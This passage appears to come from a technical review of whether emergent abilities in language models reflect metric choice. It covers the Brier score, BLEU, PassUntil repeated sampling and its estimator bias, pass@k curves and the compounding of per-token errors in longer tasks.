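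Of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed possible emergence by this formula. A high value only suggests a jump, so Schaeffer and colleagues also used the tasks Wei had sorted by hand. Emergence appeared under four metrics in those tasks, and two of them, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

These counts are less decisive than they appear. Metric names such as "gender minority bias score" suggest that many of the 39 apply to only a few tasks, so there were few curves in which a jump could appear. Interpreting the 92% also requires knowing what share of all BIG-bench curves use the same two metrics. If that share were 85%, for example, the concentration would be unremarkable. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by noting that BIG-bench often scores one task with several metrics, and that the other metrics showed no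 emergence.

They also raise the problem of multiple comparisons. Anyone who looks through enough combinations of task, metric and model family will find some jumps by chance. They estimate about a million combinations, from at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 families. Those figures multiply to about 88,000, and most tasks use only a few metrics, but the remaining combinations could still easily produce some jumps by chance.

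### Multiple choice and the Brier score

Schaeffer and colleagues note in their preprint that emergent abilities appeared most often under multiple-choice grade. Since that metric and exact match together cover more than 92% of the hand-sorted cases, multiple-choice grade alone must cover at least 46%. It doesn't depend on answer length, so length leaves at least about half of the reported jumps unexplained, and probably most of them.

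For multiple-choice tasks, the proposed explanation for apparent emergence is the cut-off between options. The Brier score removes this cut-off by measuring the squared difference between the probabilities a model assigns and the truth, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Its simplest form is (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the correct option, so lower is better. If p rises from 10% to 30% while a wrong option stays at 35%, the grade remains 0 but the Brier score falls from 0.81 to 0.49.

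BIG-bench had published the outputs of Google's LaMDA models, so Schaeffer and colleagues could re-score them. They picked tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped and found no jump under the Brier score. Berti and colleagues count only three tasks in this test and point out that one of them, on Swahili and English proverbs, showed no emergence under the original metric either.

A model's Brier score can fall because the model has become less overconfident, even if it is no better at picking the right answer. For example, on questions with two options, a small model might always put 99% on one option and be right half the time, while a larger model puts 50% on each. The larger model is no better at picking the answer, but its mean squared error on the correct option is 0.25, compared with 0.49 for the small model, and its mean log loss is 0.69, compared with 2.31.

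Something similar happened in LaMDA. Wei and colleagues found that, on three multiple-choice tasks, the average loss fell for both the correct and incorrect options as the models grew. They attribute this to less extreme probabilities in the larger models. The two losses diverged only beyond a certain size, and accuracy rose substantially at that point. Some of the smooth progress before a jump may therefore be better calibration, which helps little with choosing an answer.

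The Brier score doesn't always remove the jump when far more models are tested. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 openly available models on multiple-choice tasks. They rescaled the probabilities of the listed options to add up to 1 and used −(1 − p)² as the score, where p is the rescaled probability of the correct option, so higher is better. Under this score, the curve for a Persian question-answering task became smooth, but those for MMLU and BIG-bench arithmetic still rose sharply at about the scale where accuracy did.

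Their explanation is that the effect of scale depends on a question's difficulty. The score on the hardest questions worsens with scale and then improves, while the score on the easiest improves, worsens and then improves again. These opposing trends roughly cancel out until both groups improve together. One hard question in MMLU asks how heat doesn't flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave the correct option, from cold to hot without external energy, an average probability of 18%, and gave 29% to the option that would be right if the question asked how heat does flow. When models give a wrong option more probability in this way, the jump is delayed by what they have learned, not by answer length or the cut-off.

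### Jumps made to order in vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no reports of abilities appearing abruptly in vision models. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) attributes this to the milder metrics that vision researchers use. To test this, Schaeffer's team deliberately tried to produce such jumps.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" describes an experiment in which small transformers were trained to classify handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset. Each input was a sequence of images and labels. The share of single images classified correctly rose gradually with model size. When a sequence counted as correct only if every image in it was classified correctly, the curve looked like a published case of emergence. The paper reports a similar experiment with convolutional networks and handwritten digits. If errors are independent, a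 network that classifies 80% of single digits correctly will get all five digits right in 33% of sets of five, and a network with 95% accuracy will do so in 77%.

Another experiment used an autoencoder and involved no sequence. An autoencoder is a network that squeezes an image through a narrow middle layer and then tries to reconstruct it. As the middle layer grew wider, the average reconstruction error fell smoothly. The team then counted the share of test images whose error was below a fixed limit, and for certain limits that share stayed near zero before it rose sharply. This is the closest parallel to multiple-choice grade, because the jump comes entirely from the cut-off.

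These experiments show that a metric alone can make an ability seem to appear suddenly in several kinds of network, but they cannot show that the jumps in language models arose the same way. Schaeffer and colleagues chose the limits and set sizes that gave the curve they wanted, whereas nobody chose to score sums by exact match to make GPT-3's improvement look abrupt. They first wrote that metric choice was "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the final version, they called it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and added that language models might still have real ones.

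### Partial-credit scores that still jump

Wei and colleagues had already applied every BIG-bench metric to three emergent tasks that require a written answer, in an appendix. These metrics include BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which give credit for answers that resemble the target. Performance on all three tasks still jumped under every metric. The team left out two other tasks, one of them word unscrambling, because word-level partial credit makes no sense for them.

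Schaeffer and colleagues reply that scores on metrics that give partial credit can also change sharply. BLEU compares runs of one, two, three and four words with the reference and takes the geometric mean of the four match rates. If any rate is zero, the whole score is zero, so even a perfect three-word answer can score zero because it has no four-word runs. ROUGE-L-Sum is based on the longest series of words that an answer shares, in order, with the references. In their simulations, the ROUGE-L-Sum score fell steeply as the error rate per token rose from about 5% to 10%.

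If each word is right with probability p, independently of the others, BLEU's match rates for sequences of one to four words are roughly p, p², p³ and p⁴, and their geometric mean is $p^{2.5}$. BLEU then behaves like exact match on two and a half words, however long the answer is. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, BLEU rises from 18% to 77%, while exact match on 20 words rises from nearly zero to 12%. So the reply is correct about the form of the metric but doesn't refute the objection, since BLEU should have softened any jump that came from a long answer. The reply also doesn't cover BLEURT, which uses a trained model to judge similarity.

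The objection also has a weakness. Berti and colleagues list modified arithmetic among the tasks whose scores jumped under partial-credit metrics. But when the target is a single number, word-level metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE have no other words to credit, so they are nearly as strict as exact match. Berti and colleagues also list a periodic table task, which Wei and his co-author had classified as smoothly improving when they sorted BIG-bench by hand.

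The loss on the target answers is a cleaner check. Wei and colleagues plotted it for six emergent LaMDA tasks, including the three multiple-choice tasks already mentioned. In all six, the loss improved across the small models, up to 27 billion parameters, while the ordinary score stayed close to random. This supports the view that the ordinary score failed to show progress. But on the three tasks with written answers, the loss also had an "elbow" at the scale where the ordinary score rose sharply.

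Output length cannot produce an elbow in the average loss per token. Under a single power law, that loss flattens gradually on a logarithmic axis of model size. If the elbow marks a turn towards faster improvement, it points to a change in the models at that scale, in addition to any effect of exact-match scoring. The elbow was judged by eye from a handful of models, so it is suggestive at best. Schaeffer and colleagues allow for a theory by Ethan Caballero and co-workers in which the power law has one or more breaks. They accept that some abilities might appear abruptly because of such breaks, and others because of the metric.

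### Do the arithmetic curves really become smooth?

Berti and colleagues re-examined the GPT-3 arithmetic charts and saw irregular progress under token edit distance for several target lengths, including three- and four-digit products and four- and five-digit sums. They also object that the original paper claims a qualitative match with the theory without giving error bounds or statistical tests. The log(−log) plot would have been a stricter check than a visual comparison, although four models don't allow a very strong test of a straight line.

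Berti and colleagues' objection to the vertical axis is only partly fair. The chart meant to show emergence disappearing with more test data plots accuracy on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 10% to 100% takes up the same space as one from 0.1% to 1%. They call this an illusion of smoothness, since accuracy on longer targets still climbs from under 10% to nearly 100% by the largest model. That climb is real, but the chart also had to show whether small models do better than chance, and the difference would be too small to see on a linear axis.

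They also doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic at all, because it doesn't track the size of an error. The sum 4237 + 5487 is 9724, and a model that writes 2724 is only one edit away but wrong by 7,000. If the target is 10000 and a model writes 9999, the answer is off by one but needs five edits. This hardly matters for studying answer length, where the purpose is to count wrong tokens, but it does matter if a falling edit distance is read as growing skill at addition. Exact match also ignores the size of an error, and Stanford HAI objects that it treats an answer off by one digit as no better than one off by a billion.

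Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025) analyzed leaderboard scores for two sets of 1,186 and 4,569 models and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. This fits the suspicion that gaps between model sizes exaggerate jumps. But pooling could also explain it, because the average over many model families will rise gradually if each family jumps at a different size.

The survey also covers an experiment by Zhao and colleagues (2026, not the paper by Zhao and Ren), who trained 200 to 250 small transformers per size that differed only in their random starting point. Near the critical size, the runs split into failures and successes. The chance of success rose smoothly with size, so a chart with one run per size could look abrupt or gradual depending on luck. In a related test on MMLU, they retrained parts of two existing models and found that the scores still formed separate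 clusters when measured as loss per token, so an all-or-nothing score cannot have caused those clusters.

### A smoother metric and a useful one

People in this debate often conflate the claim that a smoother metric exists with the claim that it predicts the metric they care about. Ample evidence shows that smoother metrics exist. Whether they predict exact match depends on the metric, and token edit distance can be a surprisingly poor predictor.

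Suppose a model's five-token answers contain one wrong token on average, and all the errors are replacements, so the average edit distance is 1. Exact match is 0% if every answer has exactly one error, about 33% if errors are independent, and 80% if a fifth of the answers are completely wrong and the rest are perfect. This range narrows as the average edit distance approaches zero. At 0.1 wrong tokens per answer, exact match must lie between 90% and 98%.

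Wu and Lo found that token edit distance correlated poorly with exact match on BIG-bench's word unscrambling task. Exact match stayed low and then rose, as in the earlier reports, while edit distance improved steadily among the smaller models and then levelled off. Edit distance also failed to separate easy questions from hard ones, and the supposedly harder groups often had the smaller distance. Edit distance can stay flat while exact match rises if larger models complete more words but make worse errors on the rest. For example, if a model goes from two edits on every word to 30% perfect answers and an average of 2.9 edits on the others, the mean barely changes. Another measure, based on the similarity of text representations, also tracked exact match poorly. These results are preliminary and cover only one task, but that task is a standard example of emergence.

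The same paper reports a trade-off on multiple-choice tasks. With the raw probability of the correct option, without rescaling the options' probabilities to add up to 1, the curves for arithmetic and Persian questions lost their sharp rise, but the MMLU curve kept its sharp rise. The raw version also followed accuracy less closely, with a rank correlation of 0.87 on MMLU instead of 0.91, and the difference was larger on the Persian task. A likely reason is that raw probabilities also rise when a model learns to answer with one of the listed options, whether or not it is the correct one. If a model goes from 1% on each of four options to 20% on each, the raw probability of the correct answer rises twentyfold even though the model is still guessing.

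For a question with only one acceptable answer, the probability of the whole answer avoids this problem, since it is the chance that a sampled answer will match exactly. But past improvement in this probability doesn't establish how it will change at larger scales. Wei and colleagues wrote that their loss curves gave no straightforward way to predict the scale at which abilities would emerge. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei gives the difficulty of extrapolating from smaller models as one reason emergent abilities are notable. A smoother curve drawn after the large model exists doesn't show that its performance could have been predicted from smaller ones.

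*Emergent abilities and grokking* stresses that users often need the whole answer to be right. It also shows that a smooth measure can be hard to find, using the example of a small network that learns to compute parity (whether the number of ones in a chosen set of bits is odd or even). Both the error and the loss drop abruptly. The gradual progress appears only in the network's weights on the relevant bits, so an observer has to know which bits matter to plot a smooth curve.

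## Measuring very low success rates by repeated sampling

A smoother metric may fail to predict exact match, and somebody has to find it first. Repeated sampling avoids both problems. It keeps exact match and draws many more answers from the same model, until a success rate of one in a thousand no longer looks like zero. (Hints in the prompt can also lift a weak model off zero, but they change the task.)

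### How small a success rate a test can detect

The resolution of a test is the smallest success rate it can distinguish from zero. With 100 questions and one try at each, the lowest score above zero is 1%. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% scores zero on this test about nine times out of ten. A score of 0 out of 100 is compatible with any true rate up to about 3%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success at a rate of 0.1%, a researcher needs about 3,000 tries.

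Long answers need far more samples. With a per-token accuracy p of 0.9 and an answer length L of 100, the success rate is 0.0027%, so one expected success takes nearly 40,000 tries and almost four million generated tokens. At p = 0.92 the success rate is nine times higher, or about one success in 4,200 tries. Both models would score zero on an ordinary benchmark.

One way to measure a very low success rate is to add questions, which is how Schaeffer and colleagues found above-chance accuracy in every GPT-3 model they tested. The other is to sample more answers to each question. This also works for a benchmark with only 41 questions, although the result, however precise, then describes only those 41 questions.

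If only one sequence of tokens counts as correct, the chain rule gives the success rate without sampling. Sampling becomes necessary when many answers are acceptable, as with computer programs. Even a single answer can be written as several different token sequences. With GPT-4's tokenizer, for example, "123" can be written as one, two or three tokens.

### PassUntil

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned repeated sampling into a procedure called PassUntil in *Unlock Predictable Scaling from Emergent Abilities*. For each question, software samples answers one at a time, grading each immediately, until r answers have passed. If this takes K tries, the estimated success rate is r/K. For example, if r is 1 and the first correct answer comes on try 2,500, the estimate is 0.04%. The test score is the average of these estimates across all questions.

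To save computing time, the team set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after 100,000 tries at a question, or 10,000 for programming problems. If a question had no success by then, they estimated its success rate as zero. Easy questions take a few tries and hard ones take thousands, so most of the computing goes to questions whose success rates are too low for an ordinary test to measure.

A pilot trial tested four small public models on Emoji Movie, a BIG-bench task in which the model names a film from a row of emojis. The trial showed how many correct answers a single attempt per film can miss. The table gives the number of films, out of 41, that each model named at least once.

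| Model | 1 try | 100 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 0 | 4 | 33 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 0 | 12 | 39 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 0 | 2 | 31 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 0 | 7 | 38 |

With one try, all four models look equally incapable. With 100 tries, the larger model in each family names at least three times as many films as the smaller one. With 10,000 tries, the gap narrows again because the models have named almost every film by then.

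At such low success rates, lucky matches can affect the results. The grader accepted any output that contained the film's title, and titles such as *Big*, *Ted* and *Joker* appeared about as often in the output of small models as in that of large ones. Hu and colleagues removed nine of the original 50 films for this reason. They also restricted the method to tasks on which random guessing scores zero, since a 25% guessing rate would hide any small improvement. This restriction excludes tasks scored by multiple-choice grade, which account for many of the reported jumps.

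### Bias in the estimate

The first version of the paper claims that the PassUntil estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. The proof shows that r divided by the *expected* number of tries equals the true rate. But a single run yields one value of K, and the average of r/K is higher than r divided by the average K, because short lucky runs raise the estimate more than long unlucky runs lower it. For r = 1 and a true success rate q, the mean of the estimate is

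$$\frac{q\ln(1/q)}{1-q}$$

At a true rate of 0.5, the estimate averages 0.69. The relative error grows as successes become rarer. A true rate of 1% gives an average estimate of 4.7%, and a true rate of 0.1% gives 0.69%, almost seven times the true value. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the error, because the bias is upward for every question. The revised version, *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, instead calls r/K a maximum likelihood estimate, which is correct, and such estimates can be biased.

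If sampling continues until the r-th success, on try K, the estimate (r − 1)/(K − 1) removes the bias in r/K for r of at least 2. The last try is always a success, so the correction leaves it out of both counts. Neither version of the paper mentions this correction. With r = 2, the corrected estimate is still very noisy. At a true rate of 0.1%, its standard deviation is about 2.4 times the rate. A larger r reduces the noise but takes more tries.

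The bias may have affected the results less than the formula suggests. The paper lists success rates for two programming problems, and all nine non-zero values are whole multiples of 1/1,600. One of them, 561/1,600, cannot equal a single r/K with r = 1 or 2. The rates look like shares of successes in a fixed 1,600 tries per problem, which would make them unbiased.

### Forecasting a model with 2.4 billion parameters

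To test whether tiny success rates help with forecasting, Hu and colleagues trained two series of seven models, from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters. They trained series 1 on code only and series 2 on code and other text. In each series, they fitted curves to the results of the six models up to 1.5 billion parameters and used the curves to forecast the score of the seventh. The three tests were 47 questions about dates, Emoji Movie, and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems on which a program must pass every unit test.

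Each forecast was made in two ways. The dataset-level fit averages the scores over the test and draws a straight line on the log(−log) plot. The instance-level fit draws a separate curve for each question and averages the resulting forecasts. For questions that small models hardly ever solved, the instance-level fit estimates the success rate from the model's loss on the reference answer.

| Test (model series) | Measured score | Dataset-level forecast | Error | Instance-level forecast | Error |
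|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (1) | 5.990% | 6.550% | +9.3% | 5.987% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval (2) | 4.279% | 5.191% | +21.3% | 4.402% | +2.9% |
| Date Understanding (2) | 0.346% | 0.377% | +9.0% | 0.352% | +1.7% |
| Emoji Movie (2) | 0.2608% | 0.2381% | −8.7% | 0.3112% | +19.3% |

The 0.05% error on HumanEval quoted in the abstract must be partly luck, because even with 10,000 tries at each of the 164 problems, the standard error of the measured score could be as much as 0.3% of its value. The same method was off by 19% on Emoji Movie, where the simpler fit did better. The extrapolation was also short, since the target model is only 1.6 times as large as the biggest model in the fit. On HumanEval, the straight-line fit gives the 1.5-billion model of series 1 a score of about 4.4%, so a forecast of no improvement would have been about 26% too low. The actual forecasts were clearly better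 than that, including on two tests where the scores used were far below 1% and a conventional test would have given nothing to fit.

Results on individual problems support the earlier point that mixing questions of different difficulty flattens the log(−log) line. On one easy HumanEval problem, the success rate rose from 0.4% in the smallest model to 80% at 1.5 billion parameters, a slope of about −0.85, compared with −0.29 for the whole test. On a hard problem, the three smallest models never succeeded and the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 0.8%.

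The relation between loss and success also agrees with the chain rule. If only one answer is acceptable, the negative logarithm of the success rate should equal the summed loss on that answer. On Date Understanding, Hu and colleagues found a factor of 0.96 between the two. The factor was 0.43 on Emoji Movie, where the model writes out its reasoning before the title, and 0.22 on HumanEval, where many programs besides the reference solution pass the tests.

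### Emergence as a bend in the line

Having measured success rates for weak models, Hu and colleagues could define emergence by the shape of the curve on the log(−log) plot, where the line falls as models improve. A straight line means ordinary growth under the basic law. A line that levels off (a convex curve) means growth slower than the law predicts, which they call "sub-scaling". A line that falls ever more steeply (a concave curve) means growth is speeding up, which they call "emergence" in the 2023 version and "accelerated emergence" in the revision.

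GPT-3's three-digit addition meets this standard, but the cycled-letters puzzle, whose line is nearly straight, does not. The definition doesn't depend on how sudden a curve looks on an ordinary chart.

They then proved a theorem about tasks with several steps. Suppose step i succeeds with probability $\exp(-c_iN^{-a_i})$ in a model with N parameters. The task succeeds only if every step does, so the probabilities multiply and the losses add:

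$$\ln(-\ln \text{accuracy}) = \ln\sum_i c_i N^{-a_i}$$

At any size, the steepness of this line is the average of the exponents, weighted by each step's share of the remaining loss. Steps that improve quickly soon contribute almost no loss, so the average shifts toward the slow steps and the line becomes less steep. The line's curvature equals the weighted variance of the exponents, which cannot be negative and is zero only if all the exponents are equal. Multiplying steps with unequal exponents therefore always slows growth relative to the basic law.

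In this example, two steps each have a loss of 4 at some starting size, with exponents of 1 and 0.25. The right-hand column follows the basic law with the same starting accuracy and slope.

| Model size | Two unequal steps | Basic law |
|---|---|---|
| Starting size | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 10 times | 7% | 15% |
| 100 times | 27% | 64% |
| 1,000 times | 49% | 90% |

Hu and colleagues concluded that multi-step reasoning cannot explain accelerated emergence. Their conclusion is compatible with the $p^L$ account because the two claims concern different axes. The $p^L$ account explains why accuracy on a linear axis stays near zero and then climbs. When all steps share one exponent, their product is exactly the basic law, which is a straight line on the log(−log) plot but still looks abrupt on a linear axis. Even the slowed product in the table would give scores of zero on most tests at the starting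 size and 27% at a hundred times that size, which many readers would call emergent.

The theorem rules out multiplication alone as the cause of a downward bend like the one in GPT-3's line for three-digit addition. However, it assumes that every step follows a power law. If one step starts to improve faster at some model size, the whole task can too.

### Tasks that speed up, and competing circuits

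Hu and colleagues found such downward bends in a group of eight BIG-bench tasks in which a model must pick up an odd rule from a few examples. In one task, 2015-10-22 becomes !10!22!2015!. In another, the model must repeat a list of letters. Each task had 20 questions, with four worked examples in the prompt. Five of the eight tasks gave concave curves. The curves for the other three lacked one or two data points because the smallest models had no success even in 100,000 tries, and one of them showed a slight slowing.

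The bias in r/K is unlikely to have produced the bends. On equally hard questions with r = 1, the bias makes the line nearly a fifth too steep among models that succeed less than 0.1% of the time and barely changes the slope among models above 50%, so it would bend the line the other way. But 20 questions per task is a small sample, and not every concave curve means faster progress. On the one task of five where a minus sign stands for plus, the team reports inverse scaling, meaning that larger models do worse, presumably because they have learned the usual meaning of a minus sign too well.

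The proposed explanation is that a model contains several competing circuits, which are parts of the network that solve the task in different ways. If each circuit follows the basic law with its own constant and exponent, and the model's success rate equals that of its best circuit, then each circuit is a straight line on the log(−log) plot and the model follows the lowest line. A circuit with a small exponent may be the best one in small models, but the model's curve bends downwards once a circuit with a larger exponent does better. The idea comes from work on grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and later switches to a general rule.

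In the same scheme, guessing with a fixed success rate acts like a circuit with an exponent of zero. A line that starts flat and then falls may therefore mean only that a skill has started to produce more correct answers than guessing does.

The evidence for circuits is weak. Hu and colleagues fitted a smooth blend of two circuits to the curves, and it matched them better than a straight line did. But the blend has four adjustable numbers and the line has two, with at most seven models to fit, so a closer match is unsurprising. Hu and colleagues didn't look for the circuits inside the networks or use the blend to predict a larger model's performance, and they call their validation "superficial".

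Each series also had only one model per size. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random starting points for each size. It reports that abilities appear abruptly and at random times during training, when a model learns the attention pattern that the task requires. A bend could therefore be due to chance in a single training run, and drawing more samples from the same model would not reveal this.

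### What pass@k does to a scaling curve

Most work since then reports pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, or $1-(1-q)^k$ for a success rate of q per try. Given n samples with c successes, the standard unbiased estimate is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain no success.

A higher k makes the low success rates of weak models detectable, but it also changes the shape of the scaling curve. The following figures assume that all questions are equally hard and that the basic law holds with an exponent of 0.5. They apply to answers of any length.

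| Tries k | Size needed for 50%, relative to one try | Growth in size from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 480-fold |
| 100 | 1/52 | 3.3-fold |
| 10,000 | 1/190 | 1.9-fold |

With 100 tries, the rise begins in much smaller models and ends after model size has little more than tripled. A sudden jump in pass@100 is therefore even weaker evidence of a change in the model than a jump in ordinary accuracy. Converting pass@k back into each question's success rate per try removes the distortion.

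The effect is weaker on real tests, which mix easy and hard questions, but it is still visible. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* tested Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters on 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a harder set of competition problems, with up to 10,000 tries at each. On GSM8K, the exponent that relates the negative logarithm of pass@k to training compute rose from 0.12 for one try to 0.38 for 10,000. The fitted accuracy cap was about 14% for one try and close to 100%, effectively no cap, from about 100 tries on. On MATH, a cap of about 64% remained even with 10,000 tries.

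The steeper curves were not easier to forecast. With one or 100 tries, forecasts for the largest model settled at a relative error of about 10% in the negative logarithm of pass@k. With 10,000 tries, the relative error was larger, and the small models had to be closer in compute to the target. Most GSM8K problems have been solved by that point, so the negative logarithm is close to zero and a small absolute error is a large relative error.

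### Estimating rates below the resolution

Researchers can also learn about problems that a model never solved. On a single problem, the chance that all k tries fail shrinks exponentially with k, but the average across a test often shrinks much more slowly, as a power of k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced this to the hardest problems, a few of which have tiny success rates and remain unsolved after many tries. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the average share of failures would be 1/(k + 1), or 1% after 99 tries. They proved that the negative logarithm of pass@k falls as $k^{-b}$ when the density of success rates $q$ near zero is proportional to $q^{b-1}$. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same link in a few lines.

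Sampling each problem n times is too few to measure success rates below 1/n, but it does show what fraction of problems had no successes. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues chose a distribution of success rates whose share below 1/n matches that fraction, then used it to estimate pass@k at larger k. On synthetic data, where they knew the true exponent b, their estimate of b had about a tenth of the relative error of an estimate made by fitting a line to the pass@k values.

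Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that this method consistently underestimates pass@k for large k, and that the line fit often predicts pass rates above 100%. They fitted a beta distribution directly to the counts of successes and tries, and gave each new try to the problem with the fewest successes so far. Their forecasts came closest to the results of 10,000 real tries per problem on mathematics, programming and prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Their method assumes that every problem has some chance of success, so it cannot distinguish a problem with a one-in-a-million success rate from an impossible one. With 10,000 tries per problem, they couldn't check success rates below 1 in 10,000.

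### When many tries reward guessing

A very low success rate can come from guessing rather than skill. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved none of the AIME 2025 competition problems with one try each but 53% of them within 256 tries, so the score of zero was misleading. However, AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and blind guessing would solve about 23% of the problems in 256 tries.

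*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme case, in which the same model solved every problem in a set of probability problems within 8,192 tries. The answers take only 30 different values, so guessing evenly among them would solve 97% of the problems within 100 tries. The paper proposes reporting the share of problems on which the success rate per try reaches a chosen level. On average across five mathematics tasks, the model succeeded at least 20% of the time on 15% of the problems, and at least 80% of the time on only 1%.

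After further training with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, those shares were 23% and 12%. Such training can also raise the success rate for one try while lowering it for many. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore reports pass@k at five values of k from 1 to 256. If a scaling curve mixes models with and without this training, their ranking may differ between one try and 256.

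## Experiments that lengthen a task for a fixed model

Most of the evidence so far compares models of different sizes. Lengthening the task for a single model tests the shortcut $p^L$ more directly. If per-token accuracy $p$ stays the same at every length, the negative logarithm of the success rate grows in proportion to length. A model that copies 20 letters correctly 90% of the time should then copy 40 letters correctly 81% of the time and 200 letters 35% of the time.

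### The constant-error argument

A well-known case against language models assumes exactly this. In slides for a talk at Harvard, the machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun (2024) called models that write one token after another "doomed". He assumed a fixed probability e that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes the resulting formula, together with LeCun's caveat that it assumes independent errors:

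$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

This is $p^L$ in different notation. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, expresses the decay as a half-life. At a per-token error rate of 1%, the chance of a fully correct output halves about every 70 tokens. At 0.1%, it halves about every 700.

Miranda lists three assumptions behind the formula: errors are equally likely at every position, they are independent, and the model never recovers from them. The third assumption is questionable only when just the final result is graded and the model can correct its earlier errors. Miranda proposes testing a formula that includes a chance of recovery at each step, but reports no results. Independence isn't essential because of the chain rule of probability.

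The remaining assumption is that the error rate e is constant. Long answers are more reliable than the formula implies if e falls as outputs get longer, and less reliable if it rises. Even if e is constant, we can infer little from it about what is achievable at a given length, because a model with a tenth of the error rate can write ten times as much at the same reliability.

### A few key tokens

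Arbuzov and colleagues reply that most tokens carry almost no risk. They divide an output of n tokens into k key tokens, which depend on distant context or on knowledge of the world, and the rest, which grammar and the nearby text largely determine. With a separate error rate for each group, they write

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Suppose an output of 1,000 tokens has 20 key tokens with an error rate of 1% each, and the other 980 have an error rate of 0.001% each. The formula gives an 81% chance of a correct output. If all 1,000 tokens had an error rate of 1%, the chance would be 0.004%.

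How fast reliability falls depends on how k grows with n. If k grows as the logarithm of n, reliability falls as a power of n. If k grows as the square root of n, reliability falls faster than any power of n but more slowly than an exponential. If k stops growing and the other tokens become practically error-free, reliability stops falling.

Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark, and that they haven't fitted the formula to data. They rely most on an estimate that about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. This is evidence that key tokens are rare, but not that they become rarer as texts get longer. If their share is the same in long and short texts, k grows in proportion to n and the decline is still exponential, only slower.

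The argument is also weaker for tasks such as reversing a list, where each output token depends on one particular input token and grammar doesn't help predict it. Most experiments on task length use such tasks because they have one right answer and are easy to lengthen.

### Success rates that fall faster than exponentially

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used three such tasks. In the first, the model replaces each letter of a string with the next letter of a small alphabet. In the second, it adds two numbers of equal length. In the third, a problem from quantum mechanics, it multiplies two strings of symbols position by position and keeps track of one overall factor. The study tested Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok 4, GPT-5 and two versions of Gemini 2.5 (Flash and Pro) without calculators or code, using 100 problems for most lengths.

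The exponential law does not fit the data for any of the 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stays near 100% for short strings and then collapses much faster than $p^L$ predicts. The horizon length, at which half the answers are right, ranges from 7 to 344 positions.

A measure of steepness shows this without any curve fitting. It is the length at which accuracy falls to 20% minus the length at which it falls to 80%, divided by the length at which it falls to 50%. Under $p^L$ this ratio is 2 for any p. Hou and colleagues measured values from 0.61 to 1.55, with standard errors of about 0.04.

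Differences in difficulty between questions can't explain the steepness, because they make the average fall more gently than an exponential. The error rate per position must therefore have risen with length on at least some questions.

Hou and colleagues conclude that errors at different positions are not independent, but the shape of the curve alone doesn't establish this. Errors could be independent within each answer and still become more frequent in longer tasks, for instance because the model has to find the right letter among more letters. The prompts complicate the interpretation further because each contained ten problems, so a string of 100 letters came with nine others of the same length.

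Hou and colleagues also tested whether splitting a task into parts improves accuracy. Under $p^L$ it should not, because the chance that all the parts are right is the same as before. If longer tasks have higher error rates per step, splitting should help. On the quantum-mechanics task, Gemini 2.5 Pro's horizon length rose from about 80 positions to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained less because it often made mistakes when recombining the parts. When Hou and colleagues ignored the overall factor, where those mistakes occurred, Flash's horizon length rose from 39 to 71 with two parts and 77 with three.

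### Errors that build up to a threshold

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, ran the largest experiment of this type and proposed a mechanism. They sent about 200,000 different prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, usually 200 for each length, and all three models could write out their reasoning before answering. The paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, covers eight tasks:

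- reversing a list
- repeatedly multiplying a number by one list entry and adding another
- choosing the non-adjacent list entries with the largest sum
- listing the first moves of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with ten disks
- adding two decimal numbers
- adding them by a prescribed algorithm
- adding two binary numbers
- multiplying a number by 7869

They report that $(1-r)^L$, the success rate expected if errors are independent and occur at a constant rate r, fits their data poorly. They give no statistics for that fit, so Hou and colleagues provide better evidence on this point.

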